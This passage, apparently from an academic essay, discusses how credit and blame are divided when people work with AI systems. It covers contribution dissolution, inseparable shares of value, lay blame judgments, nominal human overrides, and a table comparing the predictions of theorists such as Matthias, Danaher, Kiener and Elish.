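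Danaher and Nyholm argue that automation weakens the first three conditions for many workers. People who maintain the machines play only a supporting role, and a warehouse worker who follows an algorithm's route has no room for creativity. People who direct the machines can claim more of the achievement. But AlphaGo's programmers could not claim its moves as their own, because the moves surprised even them.

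These conditions help show whether the credit discount reflects a real loss. Robin's helpful post did as much good with a language model as without one, and Robin published it just as freely. But with the model, Robin did less to produce the post and spent less effort, so some loss of credit seems fair. When the model was trained on Robin's earlier writing, that writing may have counted toward credit as a runner's training does, which would explain why Robin regained much of it.

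In other cases, observers seem to discount credit based on a guess about what the person contributed. Engineers penalised women more than men for using AI, though gender has no bearing on the size of the achievement. In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter (2024) distinguishes the claim that automation creates the appearance of achievement gaps from a stronger claim about the gaps themselves. When observers know only that someone "used AI", at least part of the gap may be apparent rather than real. The discount is better evidence of a real loss when they know what the person did.

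Even when the user really has achieved less, some of the credit that went to nobody in the experiment on novels may belong to other contributors. Khosrowi, Finn and Clark (2024), in *Engaging the many-hands problem of generative-AI outputs*, argue that work made with generative AI is created in the first instance by a collective. Its members include users, developers, the AI system and the people who produced the training data, and each can deserve more or less credit.

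### When nobody can say who did what

Dividing credit this way assumes that someone can work out who contributed what. In the workshop proposal *Nobody Did This*, Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues (2026) doubt that this is always possible. They use the term "contribution dissolution" for the blurring of attribution, originality and accountability when AI agents take part in shared work. People now develop ideas in conversation with an AI without separating their own ideas from the AI's as they take shape, so a log cannot recover that separation later. Even a record of every prompt may not show whether the central idea was the person's, or whether the person could defend it.

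Co-author Christoph Riedl advises workers to tell their managers exactly what they did, but this will not help those who don't know what they did.

Imteyaz and colleagues' main evidence is a study by Zindulka and others, which found that people often forget whether they or an AI produced a piece of content, especially after mixing the two. But people can forget who contributed what even when the contributions were distinct. CoTrace, the program that analyses conversations with an AI, could link many specific requirements to the messages that proposed them. The workshop's exercise cannot settle whether human and AI contributions are distinct either. Groups were to search a project's log for the origin of its main idea, but the organisers planned to write the materials themselves and announced in advance that the log would contain no definitive answer.

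A calculation gives a better reason to think that some shares do not exist. Suppose a report is worth nothing with only the person's contribution, nothing with only the AI's, and 100 with both. Removing either contribution destroys the full value, so each seems to have contributed 100, for a total of 200 in a report worth 100. People can agree to call it 50 each, but nobody could use a log to show that this was the true division. Carol's software and Dan's tyres combined in the same way to cause the crash.

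Inseparable shares are a serious problem for pay and authorship, which people often have to divide, but they matter less for answerability, because several people can each answer for the whole. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, therefore proposes that institutions identify the judgments that a person must be able to explain, endorse and correct. For example, an academic reviewer may take a criticism from an AI, check it and defend it as their own. If the reviewer submits the same criticism without understanding it, no one owns it, and a record of AI use would not show the difference. *What Makes Creation Human?* similarly bases authorship on whether a person's reasons keep shaping the work as it develops, not on how many steps the person carried out.

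Plenty of joint work still has separable parts. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), on research in information theory, considers a proof in which an AI supplied one lemma, a smaller result needed for the main theorem. The lemma remains an AI-assisted contribution no matter how thoroughly the authors check it, but they can still vouch for the whole proof. Readers can then credit each part to its source and hold the authors answerable for the whole proof.

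### From "people blame someone" to "someone is blameworthy"

The experiments and cases provide evidence on three possible failures:

- **Nobody is blamed.** This hardly ever happened. But researchers usually asked participants to rate named parties, at least one of whom had done something wrong, so "nobody" was rarely a natural answer.
- **The wrong party is blamed.** There is more evidence of this. Observers blamed people who could not have stepped in, and often blamed the AI, which cannot answer for anything or pay.
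- **Nobody is credited.** The experiment on novels suggests a small gap of this kind.

People nearly always find someone to blame, but this does not show, against Matthias, that responsibility gaps are rare. Danaher argues that people will look for a culprit whether or not anyone deserves punishment, so we should expect high ratings of blame whether or not gaps exist.

The reply would work if people blamed only those who deserved it, but the experiments suggest that they do not. Participants judged themselves more leniently than they judged others for the same accident. In Joo's studies, whether blame shifted from a company to a humanlike AI depended on the answer format, which cannot change how much blame the company deserves.

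Oimann and Tollon (2024), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, trace the dispute over gaps to an older question about which comes first, being responsible or the practice of holding people responsible. Some theories say the practice comes first, so the way people blame one another partly settles who is responsible. But that practice also excuses people for some harms, for example those they could not have prevented, so people who blame a driver who had no time to react seem to be breaking their own rule.

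There is still a good case for letting lay judgments guide accountability. People often respond to the right things, as when they blamed Henry much less for a vague request than for ordering a crime, and excused the nurse who had no control. Philosophers rely on intuitions too. *Responsibility Gaps* defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories allow and how much robust intuitions require. Anyone who uses intuitions to show that a problem exists needs a reason to ignore them when solving it. As Danaher has warned, rules that seem unjust to the public may also damage trust in the courts.

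The best reason against using lay judgments to assign responsibility is that companies could exploit the errors in them. If observers blame whoever holds the override, a company can protect itself by hiring someone to hold it. The company then has less reason to make the AI system safer, and the person it hired has no power to do so. Lay judgments are therefore a poor guide to who should pay or be punished when someone's control is only nominal. They are more useful for predicting who will face public anger, and a fair system could use them to decide which overseers need protection.

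### What each position predicts as delegation grows

| Position | Prediction as people delegate more | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | More harms that nobody could have predicted or controlled | Users get less blame for harm they did not foresee, but developers can get a lot |
| Danaher | More demand for punishment without a deserving target | People blame readily, but few stories leave everyone faultless |
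| Königs | Careless people remain blameworthy, however independent the AI | Fits Robin and the lawyers |
| Kiener | More people answerable for each harm, and no fair way to pick among them | Participants heavily blame several parties at once |
| Elish | Blame collects on overseers who have less and less control | Good where an override exists on paper, poor where the human plainly has no control |
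| Danaher and Nyholm | Fewer achievements for people who maintain machines or follow their orders | Workers who keep creative control recover most of their pay |
| Imteyaz and colleagues | More people unable to say what they contributed | Users misjudge and forget their share, though transcripts can recover some of it |

Several of these predictions could come true together. Matthias denies that a careful programmer can fairly take the blame, and Kiener says the same programmer owes the victims an explanation. Danaher's and Elish's predictions are even more compatible, because people who want to punish someone but find no one who deserves it may settle on the nearest overseer.

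To test this, researchers could describe a harm in which the developer, the deployer and the user all took due care. In some versions, the user would have a useless override. Participants would say separately who should explain what happened, who should pay and who should be punished, with "nobody" as a possible answer. If Danaher is right, many would still choose somebody to punish. If Elish is right, they would choose the user more often when the override existed. If Kiener is right, they should be less interested in punishment after a full explanation from everyone involved.

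A responsibility gap can widen while total harm falls. Suppose people doing a job cause 1,000 injuries a year, 800 of them through carelessness. After AI takes over most of the work, there are 400 injuries, 100 of them through carelessness. Injuries that are nobody's fault have risen from 200 to 300, but total injuries have fallen by 60%. A public fund could compensate those 300 people, although they would still have nobody to blame.
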